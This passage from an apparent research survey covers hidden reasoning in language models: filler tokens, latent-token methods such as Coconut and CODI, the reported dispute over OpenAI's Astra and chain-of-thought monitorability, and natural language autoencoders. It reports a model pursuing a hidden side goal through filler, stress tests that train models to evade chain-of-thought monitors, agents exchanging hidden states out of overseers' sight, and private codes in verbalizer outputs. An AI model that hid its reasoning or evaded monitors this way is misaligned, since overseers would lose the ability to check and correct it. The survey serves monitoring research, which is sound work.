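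Storing information in the position of a mark is different from the position signals that every transformer has. Attention on its own takes little account of word order, so models add information about each token's position, either to its embedding or inside the attention calculation. The same word therefore produces somewhat different hidden states in the third and the eleventh place, and a probe can tell them apart. That difference doesn't store anything about a problem, because it only reflects where the word occurred. To store information this way, the model would have to position the mark according to the content it has to store, and later recover the content from that position. A researcher could test this by moving the mark from the third to the eleventh place and checking whether the answer changes to the one that eleven stands for.

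Nobody appears to have found a model that stores information in the placement of its text without being trained or told to. Line breaking comes closest. When Claude 3.5 Haiku continues a text, its line breaks preserve the line width, and it can read that width from them later. But the width is a fact about the layout, and the model is imitating a convention from its training text. An example of such storage would be a model breaking its lines at 30 characters to remember an intermediate result of 30.

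### Rows of dots in place of reasoning

Models can also benefit from tokens that carry no information about the question. In filler-token experiments, researchers put the same sequence, such as a row of dots, between every question and its answer, so neither the sequence's words nor its layout can convey anything about a particular question. But the model still computes a hidden state at every dot, which later positions can use.

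Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained small transformers with 34 million parameters to decide whether a list contains three numbers whose digits in each position add up to a multiple of 10. In the list 01, 10, 73 and 27, the last three qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. On lists of 12 three-digit numbers, models with dots before the answer reached 100 percent accuracy. Models without dots reached 66 percent, close to guessing, despite training for five times as many steps.

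The task is hard for a small transformer because a layer of attention compares tokens in pairs, while the answer depends on triples. Each dot can hold the sum of one pair. The next layer checks whether some third number completes it, and the last token checks whether any dot holds a sum that has a match. To confirm that the dots held useful results, Pfau and colleagues froze all but the last attention layer of a trained model and retrained that layer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98 percent with 60 percent of the original number.

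The models learned this only with special training, in which half of the examples contained written solutions that listed the pair sums in a fixed order. Models trained only on dots stayed at about 71 percent on lists of 14 numbers, no better than without dots. Written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results did not help in eight of nine runs.

Every dot enters the first layer with the same embedding, whatever the model has computed so far. Dots therefore let a model do more calculations in parallel, but unlike written results, they don't allow a longer series of dependent steps. In complexity theory terms, a transformer with dots remains in the class TC⁰, the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve.

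Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler tokens on ordinary benchmarks. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had later models answer mathematics problems immediately and found that they do benefit, without any special training. On fairly easy competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45 to 51 percent when the prompt included the numbers 1 to 300 before the answer. Dots and the placeholder text "lorem ipsum" worked about equally well. Claude 3 Opus was the first model to gain measurably from filler or from repetitions of the problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations.

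| Model | No filler | Counting to 100 | Problem stated ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 17.2 |

The changes for DeepSeek V3 and the effect of counting on GPT-5.2 are small enough to be due to chance. Counting made Gemini 3 Pro much worse, although repeating the problem helped it.

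### What the states at the dots contain

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found tasks on which DeepSeek V3 does benefit from filler, including systems of equations, where it raised accuracy from 31 to 61 percent. They also looked at the hidden states behind the filler and found that these decode into recognisable steps, although the dots themselves mean nothing to a reader. On questions such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, the logit lens typically showed the first number (74) at the early dots and the second (6) at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still there, but the sum was missing.

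To test whether the model uses these states, the researchers took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. While the model answered one question, they replaced the stored values that later positions could read from the dots with those from the other question. In DeepSeek V3 with 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the candidate tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13 percent of cases. With systems of equations, the swap changed the answer in 35 percent of cases but produced the other question's answer in only 6 percent. The model clearly uses what is stored at the dots, but the low rate of complete swaps leaves open how much of the effect comes from the decoded number, partly because the model can still read the original question.

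The location matters too. In the experiments with two facts, transplanting the hidden states at only the dots where one of the numbers was readable had most of the effect, and transplanting those at the other dots had almost none. The positions still don't encode the number, because it is in the hidden state at the dot and the row of dots looks the same whatever the number is. A model that wrote its own filler could in principle encode something in the filler's length. Brauer and colleagues did have Kimi K2.5 write and count its own dots, which improved its accuracy, but they compared sequences of a set length, which rules out such a code.

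Extra computation doesn't explain every gain from filler. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 17 kinds of filler and found that the best kind depended on the model, the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt. In Qwen3-235B, the kinds that hurt multiplication most without examples helped most with ten. Multiplication without examples still improved when they prevented the filler from attending to any earlier text. The model could not have been working on the question at those filler positions, so the gain may have come from a shift in attention or in token positions. Filler can also act as a cue. Lists of animals or fruits reduced Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy to almost zero, as the model wrote long outputs instead of using the short answer format.

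Better accuracy with filler is therefore weak evidence of hidden reasoning unless an experiment also shows that the states at the filler contain information specific to the question and that the answer depends on it. When a model does reason at the filler, that reasoning may serve a goal other than the visible task. Baherwani and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a second, hidden goal of satisfying a constraint on remainders while it solved the main problem. With filler, it could do this without losing accuracy on the main problem. They tested this only on synthetic tasks and don't claim that filler would help a model evade a monitor in realistic cases of misbehaviour.

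## Latent reasoning models: are the decoded words the steps?

Latent tokens, unlike filler tokens, can carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. Researchers have mostly studied latent tokens on problems with known intermediate steps, so they can compare the decoded words with the steps a person would write down.

### How Coconut and CODI feed hidden states back

Coconut feeds the final-layer hidden state back unchanged as the next input, while a related method, CODI, first passes it through a small trained network. Both methods start the latent phase with a marker after the question and end it with another marker after a fixed number of latent tokens, six in most of the experiments below. Unlike mixtures of token embeddings, these inputs can be far from the vocabulary's embeddings.

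Both methods learn from written solutions. Coconut starts with a model that writes out every step, then trains it in stages. Each stage replaces the earliest remaining written step with latent tokens, and the training objective scores only the text that remains. In the crossword problem, once the line 10 × 3 = 30 is gone, the model must still write 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The objective doesn't specify what the latent tokens should contain, but a latent token that carries 30 makes the last line easier to predict.

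CODI trains written and latent reasoning side by side instead of in stages. An extra term in the objective takes the hidden states at a key token near the answer and pulls those from latent reasoning towards those that follow written reasoning. The latent tokens therefore have to leave the model in roughly the state that the written steps would have produced.

Recurrent-depth models, or looped transformers, repeat some of their layers instead of adding positions. Huginn-3.5B, an open research model, has two blocks at the start, four that repeat, and two at the end. With $r$ repetitions, a token passes through $2 + 4r + 2$ blocks, or 68 for 16 repetitions. A loop refines a single state in place, whereas Coconut and CODI add latent tokens that later positions can attend to separately.

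### Tasks that don't need the latent tokens

Before decoding anything, Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked whether their models needed latent tokens. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of the smallest GPT-2 and of Llama-3.2-1B on three datasets. GSM8k-Aug contains school-level word problems like the crossword one. PrOntoQA and ProsQA contain logic puzzles about invented categories ("Every yimpus is a vumpus"), where the model must work out which category someone belongs to.

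They inserted the end marker early, after zero to five latent tokens, and looked for the point after which the answer no longer changed. For comparison, they cut written reasoning short in the same way. The table gives the average percentage of the reasoning that each model needed to reach that point.

| Model | ProsQA | PrOntoQA | GSM8k-Aug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 0.0 | 0.1 | 69.0 |
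| GPT-2, CODI | 4.0 | 0.5 | 53.6 |
| GPT-2, written steps | 97.7 | 47.1 | 99.3 |
| Llama, Coconut | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.5 |
| Llama, CODI | 0.7 | 0.7 | 37.7 |
| Llama, written steps | 74.7 | 54.7 | 90.6 |

On the logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent tokens. This casts doubt on earlier work's explanation that Coconut solves these puzzles by searching the possible paths in parallel. The model might still search this way while it reads the question, or when it isn't interrupted, but it rarely needs the latent tokens to get its answer.

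Yet the Coconut version of GPT-2 solved 98.0 percent of the ProsQA puzzles, compared with 76.0 percent for a GPT-2 trained to answer immediately. Only Coconut's training data included written solutions, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer in three modes: immediately, after written steps, or after latent tokens. In the Coconut version of GPT-2, the immediate and latent modes both scored 94.2 percent on ProsQA. Across both puzzle datasets, the two modes never differed by more than 0.4 points, so the advantage came from the training, not the latent tokens.

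The arithmetic results are less clear-cut than they appear in the table. Cutting the latent phase short changes answers, but the three-mode models did better with latent reasoning than with immediate answers in only two of four cases, by 0.9 and 5.9 points. In the other two, they did 0.3 and 2.4 points worse. Written steps reached 37 to 59 percent and beat both other modes in all four cases. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to latent reasoning, since the three-mode GPT-2 solved 22.1 percent of problems with Coconut's latent tokens, while the specialised version solved 33.1 percent. Still, a model can depend on its latent tokens after training even if another model does about as well without them.

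### Searching for the steps of the crossword problem

For the arithmetic models, Dilgren and Wiegreffe projected the final-layer states onto the vocabulary and kept the top ten tokens for each. In the crossword problem, the latent phase of the Coconut version of GPT-2 produces seven states:

| State | Relevant numbers in the top three | Part of the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 10 | numbers to multiply |
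| 2 | 30 | 10 × 3 |
| 3 | none | |
| 4 | 5, 8 | numbers to multiply |
| 5 | 40 | 5 × 8 |
| 6 | 30 | first product again |
| 7 | 70 | 30 + 40 |

A search program called backtracking looks for a known solution in such lists. It starts from the answer, 70, and checks that 30 and 40 appear in earlier states. It then checks that 10 and 3 appear before the 30, and 5 and 8 before the 40. The solution counts as found if all the numbers appear in a possible order, as they do in this example.

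In the last row, state 7 decodes to "70", but this final-layer list of numbers cannot affect the answer. The model receives the end marker as its next input instead of state 7, and later positions can attend only to the layers below the top. The lower layers at that position can still contribute to the answer.

For this model, the search found the dataset's own solution in 54 percent of correctly answered problems. Adding alternative valid solutions raised the figure to 65 percent, and it reached 93 percent when the search also accepted numbers from the question as inputs to a calculation. For the other three models, the figure was 65 to 71 percent with the question's numbers and 8 to 17 percent without them.

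Accepting the question's numbers makes the search much easier to satisfy, though it is reasonable because a model that can attend to "10 minutes" does not have to copy the 10 into a latent token. In a correctly answered two-step problem where the first result feeds into the second step, only that first result has to appear somewhere among roughly seventy decoded tokens. The high figures are therefore stronger evidence that intermediate results are present than that the states lay out a complete solution.

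As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. Even when they tried five random solutions per problem and allowed the question's numbers, they found one in only 2 to 8 percent of cases. The top ten tokens are therefore not so varied that any solution would fit. But the control is fairly lenient because solutions to other problems mostly involve different numbers. Wrong solutions built from the same question, such as 10 × 8 = 80 for Carmen, would be a stricter control.

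The states rarely decode to operators such as "plus" or "times", so the search ignores operators. This doesn't matter in Carmen's case, because 3 and 10 give 30 only by multiplication. In another problem, though, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the model has to find how much she had at the start. The right answer is 100 − 40 = 60, but the model answers 140. Its states decode to 40, to 100 and then to 140, with 60 further down the list near the end. The 40 and the 100 fit both calculations, and the projection doesn't show a word for whatever makes the model add instead of subtract.

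Correct solutions also appeared in 24 to 36 percent of wrongly answered problems, although a wrong solution was then more prominent, as it was for Bailey. The method itself causes some of the search's failures on correctly answered problems. In a problem about three people's crabs, the reference solution computes 36 + 40 = 76 and then adds 46. The states decode to 36, 46 and 122, which suggests the model added all three numbers at once. Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that their figures are a lower bound on how often the models solve problems in an understandable way.

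Solutions to longer problems are harder to read. As problems went from two steps to five, the share of solutions found fell from 99 to 38 percent for the Coconut version of GPT-2 and from 85 to 20 percent for the CODI version. Liang and Pan found a similar pattern in CODI on a task that repeats a calculation. All the intermediate values were readable in short chains, but the middle ones were no longer readable in longer chains.

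### Changing the question and rereading the states

Backtracking works only if one already has the solution. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's other method, forward chaining, proposes steps and tests them. It takes the highest-ranked whole number in a state as the result of a step, then lists every combination of available numbers and operations that gives this result. It tests each candidate step three times, each time changing one number in the question, running the model again, and checking whether the state now decodes to the result the step would give. For example, if Carmen solved 6 crosswords instead of 3, a state that stores their total time should change from "30" to "60".

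One of their examples shows why a single test is not enough. Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer, and the question also contains the number 10. One state decodes to "17", which could come from 22 − 5 or, less plausibly, from 5 + 22 − 10.

| Change to the question | 22 − 5 predicts | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | The state decodes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
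| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

The implausible candidate passes the test in the top row and fails the other two. Dilgren and Wiegreffe verified a full solution in 93 percent of the Coconut GPT-2's correct answers when each step had to pass only one of three tests. The figure fell to 84 percent when each step had to pass two tests, and to 67 percent when it had to pass all three. The 93 percent is weak evidence, since a wrong step can pass one test by luck. The 67 percent may be too low, because a model can also change its approach or miscalculate when a number changes.

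These figures come from 460 problems in which every number is different and a single token. Coconut did up to 49 points worse with Llama than with GPT-2, while CODI's results hardly depended on the base model. For the Coconut GPT-2, the share of verified solutions was up to 62 points lower on wrong answers than on correct ones. A monitor could use this difference, because an answer is more likely to be wrong if no set of steps accounts for the decoded numbers.

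The test changes the question but doesn't directly edit the model's states. It therefore shows that a decoded number changes with the step that supposedly produces it, but a number that no later layer uses would also pass. To find out whether the model uses the number, one has to edit the state it was decoded from.

### Changing the latent tokens

Dilgren and Wiegreffe build on an earlier experiment that used the logit lens to decode the latent vectors of a CODI version of Llama-3.2-1B. The problems followed 20 templates with two intermediate results. In one template, a team of 3 recruits 5 people, and each member then brings in 2 more. The intermediate results are 8 members and 16 new recruits, and the answer is 24. In the experiment, the two intermediate results appeared at the third and fifth latent vectors.

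The experimenters replaced these vectors with averages over other problems. Accuracy stayed the same when those problems had the same intermediate results and fell when they had different ones. Replacing the fifth vector also made the model give the answer implied by the inserted number far more often than inserting a random vector did. This happened in only a limited share of cases, perhaps because the question still implied the original answer.

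Averaging removes most of what is particular to one problem and keeps the shared number. If the model had relied on something else in the vector, the average should have worked less well than the original. In a further test, the experimenters blurred the numbers in the question, which brought accuracy close to zero. Restoring the original latent vectors raised it to about 20 percent, compared with 55 percent normally, and averaged vectors with the same intermediate results did just as well. The number therefore seems to account for nearly all of the vectors' effect, which is close to the definition of a state used as words. But the problems were simple, with numbers only from 1 to 10, and the gap between 20 and 55 percent implies that the model also works out a good deal directly from the question.

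Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, concluded nearly the opposite, that latent tokens are uninterpretable placeholders. They trained Coconut versions of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They then swapped the latent tokens between questions and did the same with written reasoning. The figures are percentages.

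| Model | Accuracy with written steps, before and after | Accuracy with Coconut, before and after | Answers changed, written steps | Answers changed, Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8, 43.4 | 60.9, 61.0 | 52.8 | 17.9 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2, 25.3 | 39.7, 40.6 | 73.1 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2, 37.3 | 71.3, 69.9 | 62.3 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5, 23.7 | 74.4, 71.0 | 74.9 | 23.1 |

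Replacing a model's latent tokens with those from another question barely affects its accuracy, whereas replacing written reasoning this way ruins the answer. The latent swap changed up to 23 percent of answers, but the changes helped about as often as they hurt.

A second experiment pushed hidden states away from a direction that a probe associated with harmful requests. Doing this to written reasoning changed the behaviour of the two LLaMA models in 50 and 58 percent of cases, compared with 5 and 0 percent for latent tokens. On Qwen the gap was small, 12 against 10 percent. This experiment has less bearing on decoded steps, because the direction relates to how the model treats a request, not to an intermediate result.

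The latest intervention study looks at first like support for readable latent reasoning. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe latent vectors as faithful, compressed versions of reasoning steps. They studied Coconut and CODI in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A simple linear map could turn latent vectors into something close to the hidden states at the end of the corresponding written steps, and the top decoded token matched the written step 38 percent of the time. Both results show that information is present. The interventions are less favourable:

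| Intervention | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|
| Remove all latent vectors | 10.7 |
| Keep only the first | 8.7 |
| Turn an early vector towards the answer | 21.5 |
| Move an early vector one step along the gradient | 24.1 |
| Insert another problem's latent vectors | 2.5 |
| Insert another problem's written reasoning | 95.0 |

Nearly nine in ten answers stay the same when every latent vector is removed. Inserting the wrong vectors does even less damage than removing them, which is hard to explain if their content matters most. This result would make sense if the vectors partly worked like filler tokens, which help more by adding positions than by what they contain.

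Chang and colleagues put more weight on the direction of the change. After an insertion, the model moved towards the other problem's answer in 48.3 percent of cases, compared with 30.0 percent for written reasoning, and they interpret this as the transfer of a reasoning plan. But if the measure counts any shift towards that answer, however small, random nudges would produce such a shift about half the time. The two edits to an early vector are also doubtful evidence, because they were designed to change the answer. These edits changed more answers than deleting everything did, so they may have given the vector an influence it doesn't normally have, a risk Makelov and colleagues warned of for patches along optimised directions.

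Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of task. Zhang and colleagues trained their models on PrOntoQA, one of the two puzzle sets on which Dilgren and Wiegreffe found latent tokens unnecessary. They then tested the swaps on questions that mostly require knowledge. In that setup, one would expect the latent tokens to be placeholders. The result doesn't carry over to a small model doing arithmetic, where patching a number changes the answer in the predicted way.

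Model size probably matters too. A stronger model can solve more of a problem while reading it, which leaves less for the latent tokens to do. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's arithmetic tests, Coconut needed 69 percent of its latent tokens on GPT-2 but only 22.5 percent on the larger Llama, and the Llama version's steps were also harder to verify. Chang and colleagues measured small effects in still larger models, which fits this trend, though no study has varied size alone. The evidence that decoded numbers are the real steps is therefore strongest for small models on short arithmetic problems, and it doesn't justify the same confidence in the decoded states of an 8-billion-parameter model.

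### Did training make the states readable?

Dilgren and Wiegreffe raise a more basic doubt about their own result, which is that latent tokens in Coconut and CODI may decode so well because both models learn from correct written solutions. In GSM8k-Aug, those solutions are bare equations, so a latent token that replaces "10 × 3 = 30" and still has to support the next line is likely to resemble the token "30". Models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining, or from rewards for correct answers alone, would not have these solutions as a template, and vocabulary projection might fail on them.

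The best available study of a model without that template is *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), in which Lu, Yang and colleagues decoded the states of Huginn-3.5B. They gave the model short arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2 and instructed it to answer immediately, so any intermediate step had to happen inside the loop. They read the states with the ordinary logit lens and with what they call the coda lens, which first runs a state through the model's two closing blocks, as the model does after its last repetition.

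The two lenses decoded the same states differently. After the last of the four repeating blocks, the logit lens gave "inc", "unity", "friendships", "igne" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave "6", "5", "1", "7" and "2". After the first repeating block, the logit lens mostly gave numbers, and the coda lens gave words like "answer" and "clarification". A reader who looked only at the last block with the logit lens would conclude that the model was doing something alien, even though the same state looks like arithmetic with the coda lens.

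One possible explanation is that the last repeating block's output goes back to the start of the loop or, at the end, to the closing blocks, and neither use requires a format that the unembedding matrix can read directly. The coda lens is better justified at this block because the model does pass the block's output through the closing blocks, though only after the final repetition.

Lu and colleagues then tested whether Huginn reasons step by step. If it does, then in 2 × 3 + 1 it should first favour "6" and later "7". They tracked the tokens for the intermediate result and the final answer over 16 repetitions in 67 problems that Huginn answered correctly, using the most readable block for each lens. Both tokens rose quickly and together, and the final answer generally ranked above the intermediate result from early on. Around the sixth repetition, the order briefly reversed in most examples.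 The model might have been revising its answer, but Lu and colleagues did not investigate this.

This is weak evidence against hidden steps. Huginn got only 19 percent of these small problems right, so it may have had few steps to find. On harder word problems, increasing the repetitions from 4 to 32 raised accuracy only from 3.1 to 4.9 percent, while written reasoning reached at least 24.9 percent. The study also didn't patch the states, so it would have missed an intermediate result in a format that neither lens reads. Huginn differs from Coconut in architecture, skill and training, so comparing them can't show what made Coconut's states readable. A cleaner test would be to train a Coconut model to similar accuracy without written steps.

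### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Until September 2026, latent reasoning was mostly confined to small research models. Then The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model but would also make less of its thinking visible. According to Hashim, an anonymous source who knew about Astra's development identified the technique as recurrent depth. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

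Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence. In a Chinese translation of his statement published in 凤凰网's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026), he adds that he wants to prevent confused reporting from starting a race towards AI that nobody can monitor. He also calls chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and says it is getting harder for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture.

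Depth here is the number of dependent steps a model can take before it has to write a token. For a problem with 10,000 such steps, a model with a depth of 100 must write at least 100 tokens, and one with a depth of 200 at least 50. Doubling the depth lets the model take twice as many steps between written tokens, but it still needs written reasoning for long problems.

The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers. Its Coconut version passes through them seven times between the opening marker and the answer, for a total of 84 layers without any written result. Huginn has eight blocks with one repetition and 68 with 16. Both increases are much larger than Pachocki's factor of two. Yet Coconut's states are among the easiest to decode, and Huginn gains almost nothing from its loops. Depth limits how much step-by-step reasoning could stay hidden, but a model may use little of its depth, or use it in a readable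 way.

Many critics worried more about what might follow Astra than about Astra itself. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several experts expected the move to normalise the technique, leading other companies to adopt it and take it further. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that, if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the step "potentially reckless" and noted that investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct how OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI researchers said they had limited the use of looping so that Astra's reasoning would stay legible.

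Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper on chain-of-thought monitorability, which asked developers to report changes of this kind. A single ratio is a limited report because it doesn't show how the company counted depth, and outsiders can't check it against GPT-4, whose architecture OpenAI has never disclosed.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published nine days after the first news, would replace such statements with regular, externally verified figures. Its main measure is opaque serial depth, a concept from Google DeepMind that refers to the longest chain of dependent computation a model can carry out without passing through readable text. Companies would report approximate depths for all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best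 public ones of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. They could express each depth as a multiple of an open model's, computed with the same published method.

Companies wouldn't have to show anyone their architecture for verification. Outside evaluators could interview employees, who would also have a way to tell the evaluators if figures were false. Redwood Research acknowledges that the measure has gaps. Several copies of a model could communicate out of sight by exchanging hidden states, while adding little depth. Companies should therefore also describe how their agents communicate.

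The proposal includes two checks on how models use their depth. One compares a model's ability without written reasoning with its overall ability. If a new architecture raises ability without written reasoning much more than past trends would predict, it has probably made more hidden reasoning possible. The other is a stress test in which a model pursues a forbidden side task while a monitor reads its chain of thought. The testers first tell the model not to get caught, then optimise the prompt, and finally fine-tune the model to evade the monitor. If the monitor catches the model only in the mildest version, the model may not have been trying to evade it.

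OpenAI has since published evidence that monitoring has become harder. Astra's system card, which *astra is hard to monitor* quotes, reports that the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. In early December, AISI reported that its pre-release tests of models indicate that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

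OpenAI's November study, which Pachocki co-authored, partly supports his claim that the main causes lie outside the architecture, because it links reasoning without written steps to lower perplexity in the base model. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models with better base predictions can do more without writing anything down, and adds that looping can increase this ability further. draganover asks all leading developers to publish how perplexity relates to this ability in their models, as OpenAI has done. A limit on depth alone would miss this trend, because a better-trained model gets more reasoning out of the same number of layers. Separating the effect of looping from that of lower perplexity in a model like Astra would require comparing how much versions with and without the loop, but with equal perplexity,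 can solve before writing their first token.

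## Describing hidden states in sentences: natural language autoencoders

As models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, readers need more than single words decoded from hidden states. In the problem about Bailey's savings, the latent tokens decoded to "40" and "100", but no decoded word showed that the model was about to add them instead of subtracting. A sentence could express this, so several groups have trained language models to take a hidden state as input and describe it in prose.

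One such tool, the activation oracle, answers questions about a hidden state, such as "What language is this text in?" Its developers can train it only on states for which they already know the right answer, for example because an earlier instruction set the model's topic. The question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained such oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10 percent in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a response on bypassing electronic locks, it confidently gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

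A natural language autoencoder needs neither questions nor known answers. One model describes the hidden state, and a second rebuilds the state from the description alone. Both are trained to make the rebuilt state closer to the original.

### From state to text and back

The method uses three copies of the same language model. The first is the target model, whose weights stay fixed. While it processes ordinary text, the researchers collect its hidden states at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way up, and scale each state to length one.

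The second copy, the verbalizer, gets a fixed prompt with an instruction to describe a vector. The researchers replace the embedding of a placeholder token in the prompt with the hidden state. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, fewer than 500 tokens in total.

The third copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one the state came from. It reads the description inside another fixed prompt, and a learned affine map turns its own hidden state at the last token into a guess at the original. If $V$ is the verbalizer, $R$ the reconstructor and $z$ the description, the loss and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) are

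$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(h)}\big[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\big], \qquad \mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average state, so the FVE compares the autoencoder with a system that always outputs the average. If that system had a mean squared error of 0.5, an autoencoder with an FVE of 0.7 would have an error of 0.15.

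The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The researchers train the verbalizer with reinforcement learning because its output consists of separate words, and the error can't pass back through them as a gradient. For open models, they sample several descriptions of the same state and raise the probability of those that led to better reconstructions. The autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

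The FVE weights each direction by how much the state varies along it, whether or not the model uses that direction. The unexplained 20 to 40 percent could therefore be mostly irrelevant, or it could include small components that matter a great deal, like the dark directions that Qwen3-8B needs to copy from its context.

### What keeps the text readable

The loss doesn't require the description to be readable or true. If the verbalizer wrote "walrus" for a state from a chemistry question and the reconstructor had learned to reconstruct that state from "walrus", the loss would be as low as for an accurate description. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this their main objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A good reconstruction shows that the description identifies the state, but a description can do that reliably without explaining what the state represents.

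Two additions to the training keep the text readable. The first is an initial stage of training on written summaries. The verbalizer began as a copy of the target model, which had never received a state from a higher layer in place of an embedding, and it responded to one with nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list the features that a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the corresponding states, and the reconstructor to produce the states from the summaries. This stage alone usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The second addition is a penalty during reinforcement learning, based on the KL divergence, that discourages the verbalizer from drifting from how it wrote after the first stage.

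In early experiments without the summaries, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the FVE rose. The summaries prevented this, but writing quality still declined steadily during training. The researchers think that enough optimisation would probably turn the descriptions into a code, but they haven't seen it happen. They also considered whether the verbalizer might just copy the text the target model had read. It does quote some sentences, but a description of under 500 tokens is too short to hold the whole context.

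Opus 4.5 writes the summaries from the text, without access to the hidden states. The verbalizer therefore begins by imitating guesses about what a model would be thinking, and a sensible-sounding description may reflect those guesses more than the state.

### Rewording the descriptions

A code that depends on exact wording or order should break when someone rewords or reorders the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow over training. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, ran a similar test on the public autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The original descriptions had a reconstruction score of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

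| Change to the description | Share of the score that remains (%) |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89 |
| Hide the function words, such as "the" and "of" | 85 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83 |
| Shuffle all the words | 37 |
| Hide the content words | 4 |

Both tests make it unlikely that much of the information depends on the choice between synonyms or the order of the passages. But a false statement can also serve as a code, and a faithful paraphrase would preserve that code. For example, if "walrus" stood for chemistry, paraphrasing it as "a large sea mammal with tusks" might work nearly as well.

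Two other rewrites in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' test lowered the FVE substantially. One removed contradictory claims to make the descriptions coherent, and the other condensed the descriptions to two or three sentences. The researchers expected a loss from both because they remove information. The contradictory claims could not all have been true, but they may have expressed real uncertainty in the state, such as two possible continuations of a sentence, or helped the reconstructor in a way that had little to do with their literal meaning.

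Dingeto produced clear cases of the second kind in small models trained from scratch on template stories, where the correct content is known exactly. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer described a story about Mia "at the market carrying a mirror", and this example scored 0.94. Changing "market" or "mirror" to another word lowered the score by about 0.1, so the reconstructor was relying on these false words. Changing the true name "Mia" hardly affected the score.

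Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. To confirm that they were private to each pair of models, Dingeto scored the descriptions with a separate reconstructor that had never seen that verbalizer's output. The share of code words that mattered fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent, while the true claims kept their influence. If the separate reconstructor had simply been weaker, the true claims would have lost influence too. The models were tiny and had a closed vocabulary, so the result shows that the training recipe can produce codes, but not how often it does so in a large model.

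### True claims and invented ones

The descriptions contain many confabulations, which are invented claims stated with confidence. For example, when the target model read a text about Korean historical records, the description named a source, "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text doesn't mention. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than claims about details. For Opus 4.6, 64 percent of thematic claims were true of the text, compared with 28 percent of claims about named entities and 24 percent of claims about specific details. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) treats incomplete and false descriptions as a problem for both activation oracles and autoencoders, and proposes a separate training method to reduce them.

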